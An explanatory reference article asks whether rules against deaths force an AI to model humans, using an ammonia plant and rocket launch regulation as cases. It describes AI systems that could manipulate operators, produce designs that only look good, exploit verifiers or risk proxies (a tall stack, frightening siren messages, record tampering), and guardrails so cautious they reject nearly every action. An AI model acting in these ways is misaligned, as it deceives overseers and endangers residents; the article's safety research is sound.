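# Whether Casualty and Welfare Constraints Force an AI to Model Humans

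## What the question is and why it arises

Some AI safety researchers have proposed advanced AI that works only on science, engineering and mathematics and has no models of people. They expect it to be safer than other advanced AI, because a system that understands people is better able to deceive them. Suppose a company uses such a science-only AI to design and run an ammonia plant at the edge of a town. Ammonia is a toxic gas, and a large leak can drift off the site and kill people. So the company adds the obvious safety rule that there must be no deaths.

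Given a ruptured tank and the wind conditions, the system can compute the concentration of ammonia at any point downwind and how long it will last. It can't compute whether anyone dies, because its builders deliberately left people out of its model, which represents the town as a cluster of heated buildings. To apply the rule about deaths, someone must either add some representation of the inhabitants or rewrite the rule in terms the system already has, such as a limit on the ammonia concentration at the plant fence.

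The original rule is a *casualty constraint*, which limits deaths or injuries, or their probability. A *welfare constraint* more broadly limits damage to how well people's lives go, including suffering, lost health and lost livelihood, so it would also cover a leak that hurt nobody but ruined the fishery the town lives on. The figure at the fence is a *physical proxy*, a measurable physical quantity that a rule limits in place of the harm itself. If limits on physical proxies can adequately replace limits on the harm itself, the casualty constraint doesn't force the AI to model humans. If they can't, the proposal has a central problem, since hardly anyone would let a machine run a chemical plant without some rule about deaths.

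### The case for leaving people out

The usual reference for the case for being wary of AI that models humans is *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant. They observe that most research on making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe has the machine learn what people want from what they say, do or approve of. They give several reasons to be wary of this approach and spend longest on one about auditing.

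Suppose an AGI is built to design the mass transit system for a new city. Its operators first run it in a sandbox on made-up city data, then on more outlandish made-up data to see how it copes. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and arguments in their favour, and the operators must decide whether to go ahead with the real city. Kumar and Garrabrant think the answer depends a good deal on whether the system models humans. If it knows only about transit, the most likely way for it to produce a design that looks good is to produce one that is good. If it also has a model of what humans approve of, it could instead produce a design that wins approval without being good. The operators can't easily tell the difference, because their own judgement is the test. A design that looks good is therefore more likely to be good when the system knows more about what is good than about what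 looks good.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it. Kumar and Garrabrant compare it to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the material. The student's score still goes up, but it becomes a worse and worse measure of how well they know the material.

Kumar and Garrabrant admit that leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem entirely. Operators who reject every design with a visible flaw, and debug the system until they see none, are also selecting for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be much weaker, since it acts only once per round of debugging and not continually inside the system. That seems right for a handful of rounds but is less obvious for thousands.

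The next group of arguments concerns bugs. Developers may build something slightly different from what they intended, so it matters how systems close to the intended design would behave. Kumar and Garrabrant's toy example is an objective with the wrong sign. This error would make a puzzle-solver useless, but it would make a system with an accurate model of human values aim at whatever people most want to avoid. A discussion of *hyperexistential separation* on the forum LessWrong adds that an AI that never represents the full range of human values lacks the information it would need to find outcomes worse than death, so a flipped sign could not make it pursue them.

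A bug might also leave the system doing things its operators would disapprove of, such as hiding its activity from them. A good psychological model would help it do so, because it could use the model to infer which mistakes the operators will make and which loopholes they will miss. Kumar and Garrabrant write, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." They add that outsiders can pressure an AI that cares about human values by threatening what it protects.

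Two further worries rest on the idea that a system that models people may end up simulating something like a person. The first is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mind crime, the mistreatment of simulated beings that can feel pain or pleasure. The second is that subsystems with their own goals might appear inside the AI, since people are agents and a good model of an agent may itself behave like one. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling raises the second risk only slightly, and they don't claim the whole list is decisive.

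They also acknowledge difficulties with the alternative, most of which apply to the ammonia plant. A system that models people can draw directly on information about what they would find useful, and without that information it is unclear how to specify what the system should do. Tasks also contain information about people. A transit system is for human passengers, so it's hard even to state the task without describing them, and abstract puzzles still reveal something about whoever designed them. Finally, when people try to write down exactly what they want, they usually leave out things they care about, which is one reason researchers turned to learning from humans.

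Kumar and Garrabrant say that leaving humans out works only if either a human or a system that doesn't model humans turns useful tasks into well-specified tasks that don't depend on humans. Replacing "no deaths" with a numerical limit at the fence is a small example of this.

Kumar and Garrabrant also list existing safety research that doesn't use human models. It includes impact measures, which penalise an AI for large side effects on its surroundings, whatever those effects are. An impact measure seems like a natural substitute for a casualty constraint, since a plant that changes little outside its fence presumably kills few people there. But Kumar and Garrabrant remark briefly, without arguing for it, that impact measures make most sense for agents that operate directly in the real world, and that such agents will probably need to model humans anyway. If they're right, an AI running an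 ammonia plant would probably need to model humans even with an impact measure in place of the casualty constraint, because it operates directly in the real world.

### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) turned the idea into a training plan called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers train a model purely on abstract problems from these fields. During training, they use transparency tools, which let them inspect the model's internals, to make sure it isn't modelling anything outside its sandbox. The hope is that a system without detailed knowledge of human behaviour would be much less able to deceive anyone.

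Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, did not think the subject matter alone makes such a system safe, because he expected the best STEM AIs, in the limit of perfect training, to develop instrumental goals that put them in conflict with humans. The safety therefore has to come from keeping the model's thinking inside the sandbox. He thought this could fail too, because a model that considers only what is in its sandbox could still create other models that consider what is outside.

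Hubinger was hopeful about the usefulness of STEM AI. Protein folding and nanotechnology are purely technical problems with potentially enormous economic value, and solving them could help cure major illnesses. But he notes that STEM AI, unlike every other proposal on his list, can't help align later systems, because its guarantees come from not modeling humans at all.

"In any way" is a strong condition, and a casualty constraint that the system has to evaluate for itself would seem to violate it from the start. Hubinger's description also fits abstract problems, such as designing a better catalyst for ammonia, better than it fits decisions at a working plant, such as whether to vent a tank while the wind is blowing towards the town.

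A looser version of the idea allows the AI a little knowledge of people. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, describes an AI that understands material objects and technology but may model minds only in ways its designers have approved in advance. One possible requirement it lists is a reliable way to notice every time the AI tries to model a human, including when it models something else that humans partly affect. Humans partly affect much of the ammonia plant's data. Fertiliser orders rise before planting, lorries come in the daytime, and the load on the power grid drops on Sundays. A system that predicts any of this well has learned something about people, even if nobody labels it that way.

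Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, commented under the Arbital entry that the concept seemed too improbable to be worth much thought yet. He wrote that it would be shocking if people accepted so large a loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. He also doubted that the restriction would help much, since an AI that is under control until it starts thinking about people has something deeply wrong with it that will probably cause trouble in another way. The second objection is more serious here, but it doesn't answer the auditing argument, which is about how much the operators can learn from a test and applies to a well-behaved system as much as to a bad one.

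Today's leading systems are very different from any of these designs. Developers train them first on what the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, on the Limitless Podcast, called "trillions of tokens of human thought" (a token is a word or part of one), and then on the mathematical and coding puzzles.

### A matter of degree, or a line that an overseer can see

Garrabrant returned to the subject in February 2021 in a conversation with Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind. The conversation appeared that August as Bensinger (2021), *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. Both thought that modelling humans is close to manipulating them and that some tasks encourage such modelling more than others, but they disagreed about what follows from this.

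Shah proposed rating how much a system models humans on a scale from 0 to 10, rather than treating it as a yes-or-no question. He claimed that a system's place on the scale depends mainly on what people try to get it to do, and much less on whether it was trained on human feedback. On a broad enough definition, he said, there is always some incentive to model humans, because an AI needs some information about human preferences to do anything people like. But an AI that does physics under human supervision may still learn little about humans. In his summary, he favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, and putting the technical effort into better oversight.

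Garrabrant's main concern was that an overseer who sees a system from the outside, or sees only part of its inside, would find it hard to tell modeling humans from manipulating them. He was less concerned that a system which models humans might suddenly start to manipulate them. He guessed that with twenty years of serious effort, researchers might learn to distinguish a model thinking superintelligent thoughts about physics from one thinking about humans. He saw no hope of distinguishing a model that is trying to manipulate a person from one that is reasoning about that person legitimately. So the restriction should cover all thinking about people, because that is the only boundary anyone could check.

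Shah's view shifted a little during the conversation. He accepted that feedback on *how* a system reasons, rather than on its results, gives it much more information about humans, perhaps ten times as much for a physics task (a number he said he had made up), though the difference would hardly matter for marketing. He also objected that while a STEM AI only somewhat smarter than humans seemed to him the lower-risk option, a far more capable one seemed frightening, because a system seeking more resources would have a reason to study the outside world, including the people in it. Garrabrant replied that he didn't want anyone to rely on the approach forever.

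Neither man discussed casualty rules, but their positions imply different answers about the plant. For Shah, running a chemical plant beside a town already takes more modeling of humans than designing a catalyst does, and the rule adds a bit more. For Garrabrant, the amount matters less than whether the rule puts thoughts about people into a system that an overseer hoped would be free of them. A limit on ammonia at the fence would not do that, but a forecast of how many residents will close their windows when the siren sounds would.

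### What a rule about deaths has to know

When Shah proposed his scale, Garrabrant joked that they could now have one dimension instead of zero. For a rule about deaths one dimension is still too few, because "modelling humans" covers several things that a system can have separately. The following division into four kinds of knowledge is this reference's own way of sorting the cases, and none of the authors above uses it:

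- *Location*: where people are and when. The town lies to the east, and a night shift works near the storage tanks.
- *Body*: what injures or kills a person. For ammonia this means how much of the gas a pair of lungs can take, and for how long.
- *Behaviour*: what people will do. They may stay indoors when the siren sounds, or go out to see what is happening.
- *Preferences*: what people want. Some residents may accept a small risk for the sake of the jobs, and some would rather stay at home than leave during a leak.

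In this report, a human model is any representation inside a system that lets it predict one of these. This definition includes a dose table for the human lung, so it is broader than what Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind, which was models of human preferences, cognition and behaviour.

The difference matters because their arguments don't apply equally to the four. The worries about audits and manipulation concern models of behaviour and preferences. Knowing what concentration of ammonia stops a person breathing doesn't help a system persuade a safety inspector. Mind crime also requires a model of a mind, not just a body. A reversed sign, however, can be dangerous without any model of minds. If a planner knows where people are and what kills them, flipping the sign on "no deaths" leads to about the worst result a chemical plant can produce. A physical proxy offers only limited protection.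 If the sign is flipped on the limit at the fence, the system tries to make the ammonia there as concentrated as possible. This endangers people even if the system has no model of the harm, because the engineers chose that quantity to track death. The argument about threats doesn't depend on psychology either, since a blackmailer can exploit an AI that protects people's lives even if the AI has no model of their minds.

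To satisfy a casualty constraint, an AI seems to need to model people's locations and bodies in nearly every case, and their behaviour in many. It rarely needs to model their preferences. A welfare constraint is harder to satisfy without modelling preferences, at least when it covers more than health, because whether losing a livelihood or being evacuated makes someone's life worse depends partly on what that person wanted.

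None of this yet settles whether *the AI* needs the knowledge, so this reference draws a second distinction of its own, about who holds it. Three parties can: the people who write the rule; a verifier, which is a separate component that uses a model of the world to check each proposed action against a precise statement of unacceptable outcomes; or the planner, which is the AI that proposes the designs and actions. Garrabrant worries mostly about the planner, because it is the most capable part and the one whose thinking an overseer most needs to be able to read.

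When the limit applies at the fence, the people who wrote the rule supply nearly all the knowledge about humans. They knew what lungs can tolerate, and they handled location by assuming that someone is always standing at the fence. The planner gets a number and a line on a map. It would be odd to say that this rule forces the planner to model humans, or that the rule uses no knowledge of them.

The arrangement has two weaknesses. The constraint reflects only what its writers knew when they wrote it, so if the company later moves the fence inwards to make room for a public footpath, the planner cannot tell that anything important has changed. The planner may also exploit the proxy without any notion that it is doing so. If a tall stack carries the gas over the sensors at the fence and down onto the town, and is cheaper than a better valve, a planner that minimises cost has reason to choose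 the stack. Moving the knowledge into a verifier would help with both problems, since a verifier can have an up-to-date map of the town and check the air there as well as at the fence. But the planner can then learn from the verifier's refusals. Once the verifier has rejected enough plans for releases to the east and passed the same plans to the west, a capable planner will have worked out that something to the east matters, and roughly how far away it is.

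## Guaranteed safe AI and a checkable specification of harm

The most developed proposal for a separate verifier is *guaranteed safe AI*. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this name to a family of designs in which an AI comes with a quantitative guarantee about its behaviour. The framework is useful here because it splits a safety check into parts, so we can see which parts involve people, although it wasn't designed to keep knowledge of people away from the planner.

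Dalrymple and colleagues object to current practice because testing doesn't give a guarantee. Suppose a driverless car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in. Its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same, and human drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars once they are used to them. Dalrymple and colleagues would prefer something like the theory engineers have for bridges. By the figures they cite, about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

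### One rule, part by part

Suppose the company wants a guarantee that no human is harmed by the ammonia plant.

The *world model* predicts what happens if the AI takes a given action. In the formal version, it takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and over what the AI observes, because the designers may not know which distribution is right. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every future effect relevant to the rule. It therefore has to include the town's residents, where they are, and what the gas does to them. A model that shows the town only as a cluster of heated buildings doesn't meet this requirement.

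The *safety specification* takes the world model and the AI's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and returns a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that someone is harmed. Someone has to define harm first, which is hard in general, though formal definitions exist. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives one based on causal models. Whoever writes the definition has to decide whether an hour of coughing counts, which takes some knowledge of bodies and a judgement about what matters to people. The company also needs a figure for acceptable risk. Dalrymple and colleagues think collective deliberation should ideally set it, so the residents' preferences can enter the rule as a single number without any machine modelling them.

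The *verifier* calculates the probability of harm or an upper bound on it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, where ad hoc testing scores 1 and a sound proof that humans can read and check scores 10, and they think a strong guarantee needs at least an 8. All the knowledge of people is in the verifier's two inputs, the world model and the specification. The verifier would do the same calculation if the symbol for a resident stood for a crate of eggs, provided the world model included how much ammonia spoils an egg.

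If the number falls in the permitted range, the AI has its *quantitative guarantee*, but only relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that provably satisfies the rule in the model will satisfy it in the real world for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a one in ten thousand chance of error per step, this lower bound falls to about 37% after ten thousand steps. The least reliable part of the model therefore matters most, and at a plant beside a town that is probably the part that models the residents.

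Some rules don't mention people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with easy cases, such as DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens or AI chips that provably stop working outside a given area. These rules use physical proxies for harm. For the synthesiser, somebody who knew which pathogens are dangerous to people wrote the list of banned ones, and the machine only has to check a sequence against it.

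### What physics doesn't supply

The most ambitious world model that Dalrymple and colleagues consider is formally verified against the laws of physics. They concede that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not be enough for safety. For example, whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Physical laws determine how a cell will change given its contents, but we need data to know what those contents are.

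This is a problem for an AI that knows only physics, but less of one for a science-only AI more broadly. Physiology is a science, and a system trained to fold proteins will learn a lot about cells anyway. Its builders could teach it what ammonia does to a lung without teaching it anything about how people think. So they have to decide whether to include human bodies in the science it learns or exclude them as knowledge about people, and the arguments about manipulation give little reason to exclude them.

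Human behaviour is harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the world model will likely have to include it in many cases. They doubt that anyone can make such a model both accurate and interpretable, and note that a highly accurate one would amount to an AGI. If so, a verifier that relied on accurate predictions of people would contain the kind of system that Kumar and Garrabrant were wary of.

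Designers could try to avoid this by replacing harm with a proxy that is easier to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that Goodhart's law applies to such proxies, so the specification has to be more accurate when the planner is more capable.

Dalrymple and colleagues reduce the problem by requiring a specification that a system can satisfy completely, so that it then has no reason to push further. Once the ammonia at the fence is below the limit, the AI gains nothing by driving it lower. But it can still choose the cheapest plan that meets the limit, which could be the tall stack.

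### Allowing for everything people might do

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to handle behaviour through *nondeterminism*, meaning that the world model contains a set of things each person might do rather than a prediction of what they will do. The term doesn't mean randomness here. The verifier must show that the rule holds for every combination of these possible actions. People can read and check such a set even if nobody can accurately model how anyone chooses from it. The simplest version is a worst-case bound on behaviour. A driverless car relies on one when it keeps enough distance to stop however hard the car in front brakes.

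The paper doesn't work out how much this restricts the actions the AI is permitted to take, but a made-up example shows how the restriction arises. The plant's AI proposes to vent a tank, and the rule allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm. One resident lives close enough for the gas to matter. Her chance of harm is 1 in a million if she stays indoors and 1 in 100 if she goes out to look. Past drills suggest that she goes out one time in 200. With a predictive model, the verifier averages over the two cases, gets about 1 in 20,000, and approves the plan. With a nondeterministic model, it has to use the worst case, 1 in 100, and rejects the plan.

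A nondeterministic model permits only actions that a predictive model over the same behaviours would also permit, and usually fewer, because the worst case is never better than the average. How many fewer depends on which behaviours the model includes. If it includes a resident climbing the fence and opening a valve, no plan for running the plant will pass. Somebody has to rule this out, which requires knowing something about people, such as how high they can climb and how fast they can run. This takes a much smaller model of humans than predicting what the resident will do, and the people who write the world model can have that knowledge themselves.

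The designers also have intermediate options, because the set can include random behaviours. They might assume only that the resident goes out somewhere between never and one time in 150. The worst case is then about 1 in 15,000, and the plan passes again. But it passes only because of a prediction about her, and the guarantee fails if she becomes more curious. With the wider set, the guarantee would hold however her habits changed.

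Dalrymple and colleagues also allow one system to combine rigorous models of its own sensors with weaker models of the social world. This seems sensible for the plant, because the company can know much more about its valves than about its neighbours.

### Four examples, and a robot with no people in its world

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch eight applications in a few lines each. The four below differ a lot in how much they include about people. The right-hand column applies the division into location, body, behaviour and preferences. This is an interpretation, since the paper doesn't sort the applications by kind of knowledge.

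| Example | What the specification requires | What the world model includes | Knowledge of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | An ordered "rulebook" of rules, with a smaller core for a backup system | Road users and their behaviour, the road, the weather, and models of humans with their preferences and objectives | Location, behaviour, preferences |
| Medical diagnosis | Precise diagnosis and effective treatment advice | The human body and environmental causes of disease | Body |
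| Nucleic acid screening | Rejecting sequences that could help make pathogens or toxins, and accepting beneficial ones | How molecular structure relates to disease | Body |
| Climate stabilisation | A stable climate and a healthy ecosystem | Climate dynamics under different interventions | None listed |

Driving requires the most complete model of humans, because whether a car hits people depends partly on what they do next. A system that screens DNA orders needs a much less complete one. Its specification covers what a customer could do with a sequence, so the designer can assume the worst case without modeling what the customer intends.

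The medical example looks incomplete. Treatment advice usually involves trade-offs, such as between a longer life and a more comfortable one, and a model of the body doesn't include how the patient weighs them. A system built from this sketch could avoid medical mistakes and still recommend treatments its patients don't want.

The climate example leaves people out entirely, though they cause the emissions and live with the results. A geoengineering plan could meet the specification by keeping the climate stable and the ecosystem healthy, even if it moved the rain away from a region's farms. The proxy works as a casualty constraint only to the extent that a stable climate keeps people safe, and it omits much of what a welfare constraint would cover.

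A fifth example, of household robots, shows how easy it is to leave people out of the world model. The specification prohibits harm to humans, but the world model lists only the layouts of homes, the tasks and the constraints on the robot. The framework requires the model to cover everything relevant to the specification, so it should include the residents too. Without them, nobody can check whether the robot would harm them. The examples are only sketches, though, and anyone building the robot would presumably add the residents.

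### Harm as a yes-or-no variable

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work on the verifier. They want a guardrail that checks each action just before the AI takes it and rejects it if the risk is too high. This is difficult because many theories of the world fit the data, and these theories may differ on what is harmful.

Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which one. Going by the average opinion is risky because the member who is right may be in the minority. If the committee goes by its most worried member, its estimate of the harm can't be too low. Some theories are much less plausible than others, so the guardrail considers only the plausible ones. It keeps a theory if that theory's probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and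 all likelier theories. It then uses the highest probability of harm under any remaining theory. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk never exceeds this figure.

In this scheme harm is a variable H that equals 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Bengio and colleagues don't define harm. They assume that someone has specified it, possibly in ordinary language, and that any ambiguity shows up as uncertainty between theories. Developers don't have to write down a safety constraint, but they need a process that produces data about harm, which the paper leaves to future work. The labels in that data then have to supply the knowledge about people, because whoever decides that one ammonia leak was harmful and another wasn't has to know how ammonia affects lungs, and perhaps fisheries.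 H also has the same value for a coughing fit as for a hundred deaths, unless the labellers don't count coughing as harm.

The proofs would hold equally well if H meant that ammonia at the fence had exceeded its limit. The paper's experiment defines H without reference to people. An agent chooses among the ten arms of a slot machine for up to 25 turns, and harm occurs when the machine explodes, which happens if a payout exceeds a threshold.

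The experiment also comes closer than anything else in this literature to measuring how much reward an agent loses through worst-case caution. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail. With α close to 0, the guardrail kept many theories and rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent died often. These theories concern payouts rather than people's behaviour, but the mechanism is the same as with the resident, because adding possibilities to a worst case can make it worse but never better. Bengio and colleagues list limiting overcaution first among their open problems.

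They also raise a problem about records. Suppose one theory says H is 1 when harm has occurred, and a rival says H is 1 when someone has *recorded* harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so the data can't show which is right. An AI that acted on the rival theory would not count a leak as harmful if its victims were never recorded. The cautious guardrail can keep considering both theories. If the correct one also treats tampering with the records as harmful, the AI can try to avoid the first instance of tampering, but this requires someone to have thought of tampering beforehand.

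### ARIA's programme, from 2024 to 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder, set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to build such systems, with David Dalrymple as its first director. The programme's original thesis, ARIA (2024), contains a concrete example of a harm specification. In words, it says:

> The probability that some person v is harmed if the AI controller runs but not harmed if it does nothing must be less than 10⁻⁴.

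The formula requires the world model to represent people as individuals, or at least to follow the same person through both versions of events, so a forecast of total casualties would not be enough. The formula leaves "harmed" to be defined separately. A revised edition of *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) names the example predicate "Injured", which fits a casualty constraint better than a welfare constraint. The bound limits the probability that *anyone* is harmed, so a plan with a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing one person and a plan with the same chance of killing the whole town both pass.

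The comparison with doing nothing also has odd effects at a working plant. If a tank is overheating and gas would reach the residents even if the AI did nothing, harm to those residents doesn't count against the AI, however badly it handles the tank. Doing nothing always passes, since it can't be worse than itself. And whether the gas would have reached the residents may depend on whether the night shift would have noticed in time, so the verifier needs a model of how the staff would have behaved, even though the rule seemed to be only about physical harm.

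The programme has since changed direction. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said that frontier models had improved faster than he expected. Funding a dedicated team to develop specialised machine learning no longer seemed worthwhile, because many of the abilities the team was meant to produce would soon arrive without it. The programme would instead broaden its mathematical tools. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

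In May 2026 Ammann, the programme's new director, set out version 2.0 of the thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. The new version moves £18 million from machine learning to the tools and makes cybersecurity the initial focus. It keeps the do-nothing comparison as an example of what a specification might contain.

A firewall is a good place to start for avoiding models of people. Its designers can specify which connections it should let through, and a hospital's patients benefit without appearing in the proof. For the same reason, a verified firewall would tell us little about whether anyone can write a workable specification of harm. The reasons given for the pivot were the pace of AI and the need for quicker results, so it shouldn't be read as a sign that the harm specifications had failed. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to medical devices, transport and energy. She also plans research on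 how the people affected can deliberate about acceptable risks, which would put their preferences into the specification through a human process.

### Does the planner learn about people anyway?

This suggests a division of labour for the ammonia plant. A science-only AI that models tanks, valves and gas would do the planning, and the verifier's world model and specification would represent the residents.

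Neither the 2024 framework nor ARIA proposes a planner that lacks knowledge of people. The planner in Dalrymple's design is an adapted copy of a frontier model, so it already has a great deal of that knowledge. Dalrymple and colleagues do describe an AI that works only with a theorem prover and has no significant knowledge of the world outside mathematics and computer science, but that AI finds proofs for the verifier and is not the planner. None of these works reports an experiment on what a planner without knowledge of people would learn from a verifier that has it, so the rest of this section is inference.

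What the planner learns about the residents depends largely on whether the verifier's verdicts are used to train it. If the company trains the planner on engineering, freezes it, and only then checks its finished plans, the operators discard any plan that fails and ask for another. The accepted plans then reflect where the residents live, but the planner has learned nothing about them because it hasn't changed. This process still selects to some extent for plans that exploit the verifier's mistakes, as with Kumar and Garrabrant's rounds of debugging, and the selection grows with the number of plans the operators try.

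If training does use the verdicts, the planner can learn a good deal from them. Dalrymple describes two ways to use a verifier in training. With *shielding*, the planner's practice runs leave out any action the verifier would reject. With *counterexample-guided* training, the verifier supplies specific cases in which the specification fails, and these become extra training data. Even with only yes-or-no answers, a planner that can vary one quantity, such as the size of a release, can find the verifier's threshold to one part in a thousand in about ten tries by halving the range each time. A counterexample gives the planner more information. For example, "This plan fails in a west wind at half past eight on a weekday" nearly reveals the school's location.

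This might not amount to a human model. A planner trained beside a single town might learn only a map of places where releases fail, which would be useless if the town moved. A planner trained on a hundred towns would do better by learning what the forbidden places have in common, such as heated buildings and traffic that comes and goes at regular hours. It could then predict where people will be, so it would have a human model in the sense used here, whether or not it has any concept of a person.

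What the planner can learn is limited by what the verifier's side contains, so nondeterminism can make up for some of its drawbacks here. Suppose the world model *predicts* whether residents stay indoors, and the planner also controls the siren. The planner may discover that a louder or more frightening message gets more venting approved, because the model predicts that more people will stay inside. It would then have learned to influence people from the verifier's answers alone. If the world model instead allows for every resident going out whatever the siren does, changing the message never changes the verdict, and the planner gains nothing by experimenting with it. The planner can still learn where people might be and what dose harms them, but that knowledge is not the main concern about manipulation.

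Nondeterminism doesn't help with people whom the world model has missed. Suppose it omits some allotments outside the town where a few residents garden at weekends. Releases in that direction pass the check, and if they are cheap, a planner trained on the verdicts will come to favour them without detecting the mistake. Bengio and colleagues list the general version as an open problem, asking how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple argued that a proof checker's feedback is much harder to exploit than ordinary tests, since the AI must prove that its work is correct in all cases. This is a real advantage, but the proof covers only the cases in the world model, which leaves out the gardeners.

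The company could reduce both problems by using two checks. It could train the planner against a crude verifier that contains only fixed keep-out zones, and reserve the detailed model of the residents for a final check whose results are never used in training. The planner would learn the zones and little else about the town. However, more of its plans would fail the final check, and each failure would tempt the company to use the reason for it in training.

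## Rocket launches and the choice between clearing an area and counting casualties

US rocket launches already go through both checks suggested for the ammonia plant, one using keep-out zones and the other using a detailed model of the people at risk. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches under Part 450 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which has covered all such launches since March 2026 (Smith, *FAA Moves to Single Licensing Framework for Commercial Space Launches*, 2026). A launch company can keep the public away from places where debris may fall, or it can calculate how many people the debris would hurt and show that the number is low enough. A launch to orbit normally needs a combination of the two. A rocket's guidance computer has no model of people, so launches are a good test of whether a machine without one can satisfy a casualty constraint.

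### Expected casualties

eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* sets the US limits on launch risk. A company may launch only if the expected number of casualties among the public, from falling debris, toxic gas and distant blast effects combined, is at most 1 in 10,000. A casualty is a death or a serious injury, so minor injuries and property damage don't count. No individual member of the public may have more than a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of becoming a casualty in any one launch. People working at neighbouring launch sites have looser limits of 2 in 10,000 for the group and 1 in 100,000 for each person.

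An expected number is an average over many imagined repeats of the same event, as the textbook chapter *Risk Concepts, Metrics and Definitions* explains. Ten thousand launches that were each exactly at the limit would cause about one casualty between them. To calculate the number for debris, analysts divide the map into cells and add up the risk in each:

> Expected casualties = sum over all cells of (impact probability × casualty area × population density)

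The impact probability is the chance that a piece of debris lands in the cell. The casualty area is the area around the impact where a person would be killed or seriously injured. In practice, analysts repeat the calculation for each type of fragment and each type of shelter.

Suppose a fragment has a 0.001 chance of landing in a suburb, its casualty area is 100 m², and the suburb has 0.001 people per m², or 1,000 per square kilometre. The expected number of casualties is 0.001 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.0001, which is exactly the limit. Any additional risk to people elsewhere would put the launch over it. Now suppose the fragment has the same chance of landing in a stretch of open ocean with one ship and a crew of 20 per 1,000 square kilometres. The density falls to 0.00000002 people per m² and the expected number of casualties to 2 in a billion, which is 50,000 times below the limit. Even if the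 fragment were certain to land there, the expected number would be only 2 in a million.

The individual limit applies to each person's risk separately. If the suburb covers one square kilometre, each of its 1,000 residents has a 1 in 10 million chance of being hit, which is well within the individual limit, even though the suburb as a whole is right at the collective one. A family of five in a lone farmhouse, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance, would be within the collective limit, but each member would have ten times the risk the individual limit allows.

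These two limits also require different knowledge. To check the individual limit, analysts can imagine someone standing at every point on the map, as the engineers did at the ammonia plant's fence, without knowing whether anyone lives there. They need a model of human bodies but not of where people are. The collective limit applies to the total risk to everyone actually present, so checking it requires a map of the population.

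An average also doesn't show how bad the worst outcomes are. A 1 in 10,000 chance of one casualty gives the same number as a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a hundred. The FAA therefore has a separate rule about disasters. The company must have a flight abort system, show that the rocket is reliable enough, or show that any foreseeable failure, if it happened, would cause no more than 0.001 expected casualties outside the areas the company controls. FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024) describes an accepted way of meeting this rule. If a single failure were certain to drop the fragment on the suburb, that failure would cause an expected 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 casualties, a hundred times too high for the third option. ARIA's example specification has no such rule.

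### The people in the calculation

The population density in the formula comes from what the regulations call a population exposure analysis. According to the eCFR, this has to include:

- where people are, and how this changes over time;
- how many of them are in buildings and in each type of vehicle;
- how vulnerable they are to the debris;
- data that are reliable, accurate and timely.

In a further analysis of the debris, analysts use a "representative person" and work out how much protection a roof, car or ship gives. For blast effects at a distance, they also consider the types of windows in surrounding towns and the time of day, because broken glass can injure people many miles from an explosion. The company must list at least the ten population centres that contribute most to the total risk.

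This is a detailed human model by the definition used here. It covers people's locations and bodies, and their behaviour only as habits, such as how many are indoors at three in the morning. It does not include their preferences.

The rocket doesn't need this model, even to protect people by ending its own flight. Before the launch, analysts use the population data to set *flight safety limits*, which define when the rocket has strayed too far. During the flight, the safety system compares the rocket's position, speed and other data with those limits and ends the flight if the rocket crosses one.

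Setting the boundaries takes care because aborting a flight can itself hurt people. Destroying a rocket above a town may do more harm than letting it continue out to sea. The regulations therefore require limits that don't trigger an abort when continuing the flight would carry less collective risk. Analysts compare these risks beforehand, so the safety system doesn't have to do so during the flight. This works well for rockets because the population hardly changes during a flight of a few minutes. A chemical plant runs for decades, so somebody would have to keep redrawing its boundaries as the nearby town grew.

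### Clearing the area instead

A *flight hazard area* is a region of land, sea or air that the company has to survey, publicise, control or evacuate to keep the public safe. In the simplest method, called physical containment in the regulations, the company shows that the rocket doesn't have enough energy for any hazard to get outside the area, and then makes sure that no member of the public is inside. In the formula, the population density is then zero inside the area and the impact probability is zero outside it, so the expected number of casualties is zero however fragile people are. This method requires very little knowledge of human bodies, but it only suits small rockets, because a rocket bound for orbit has far too much energy to contain.

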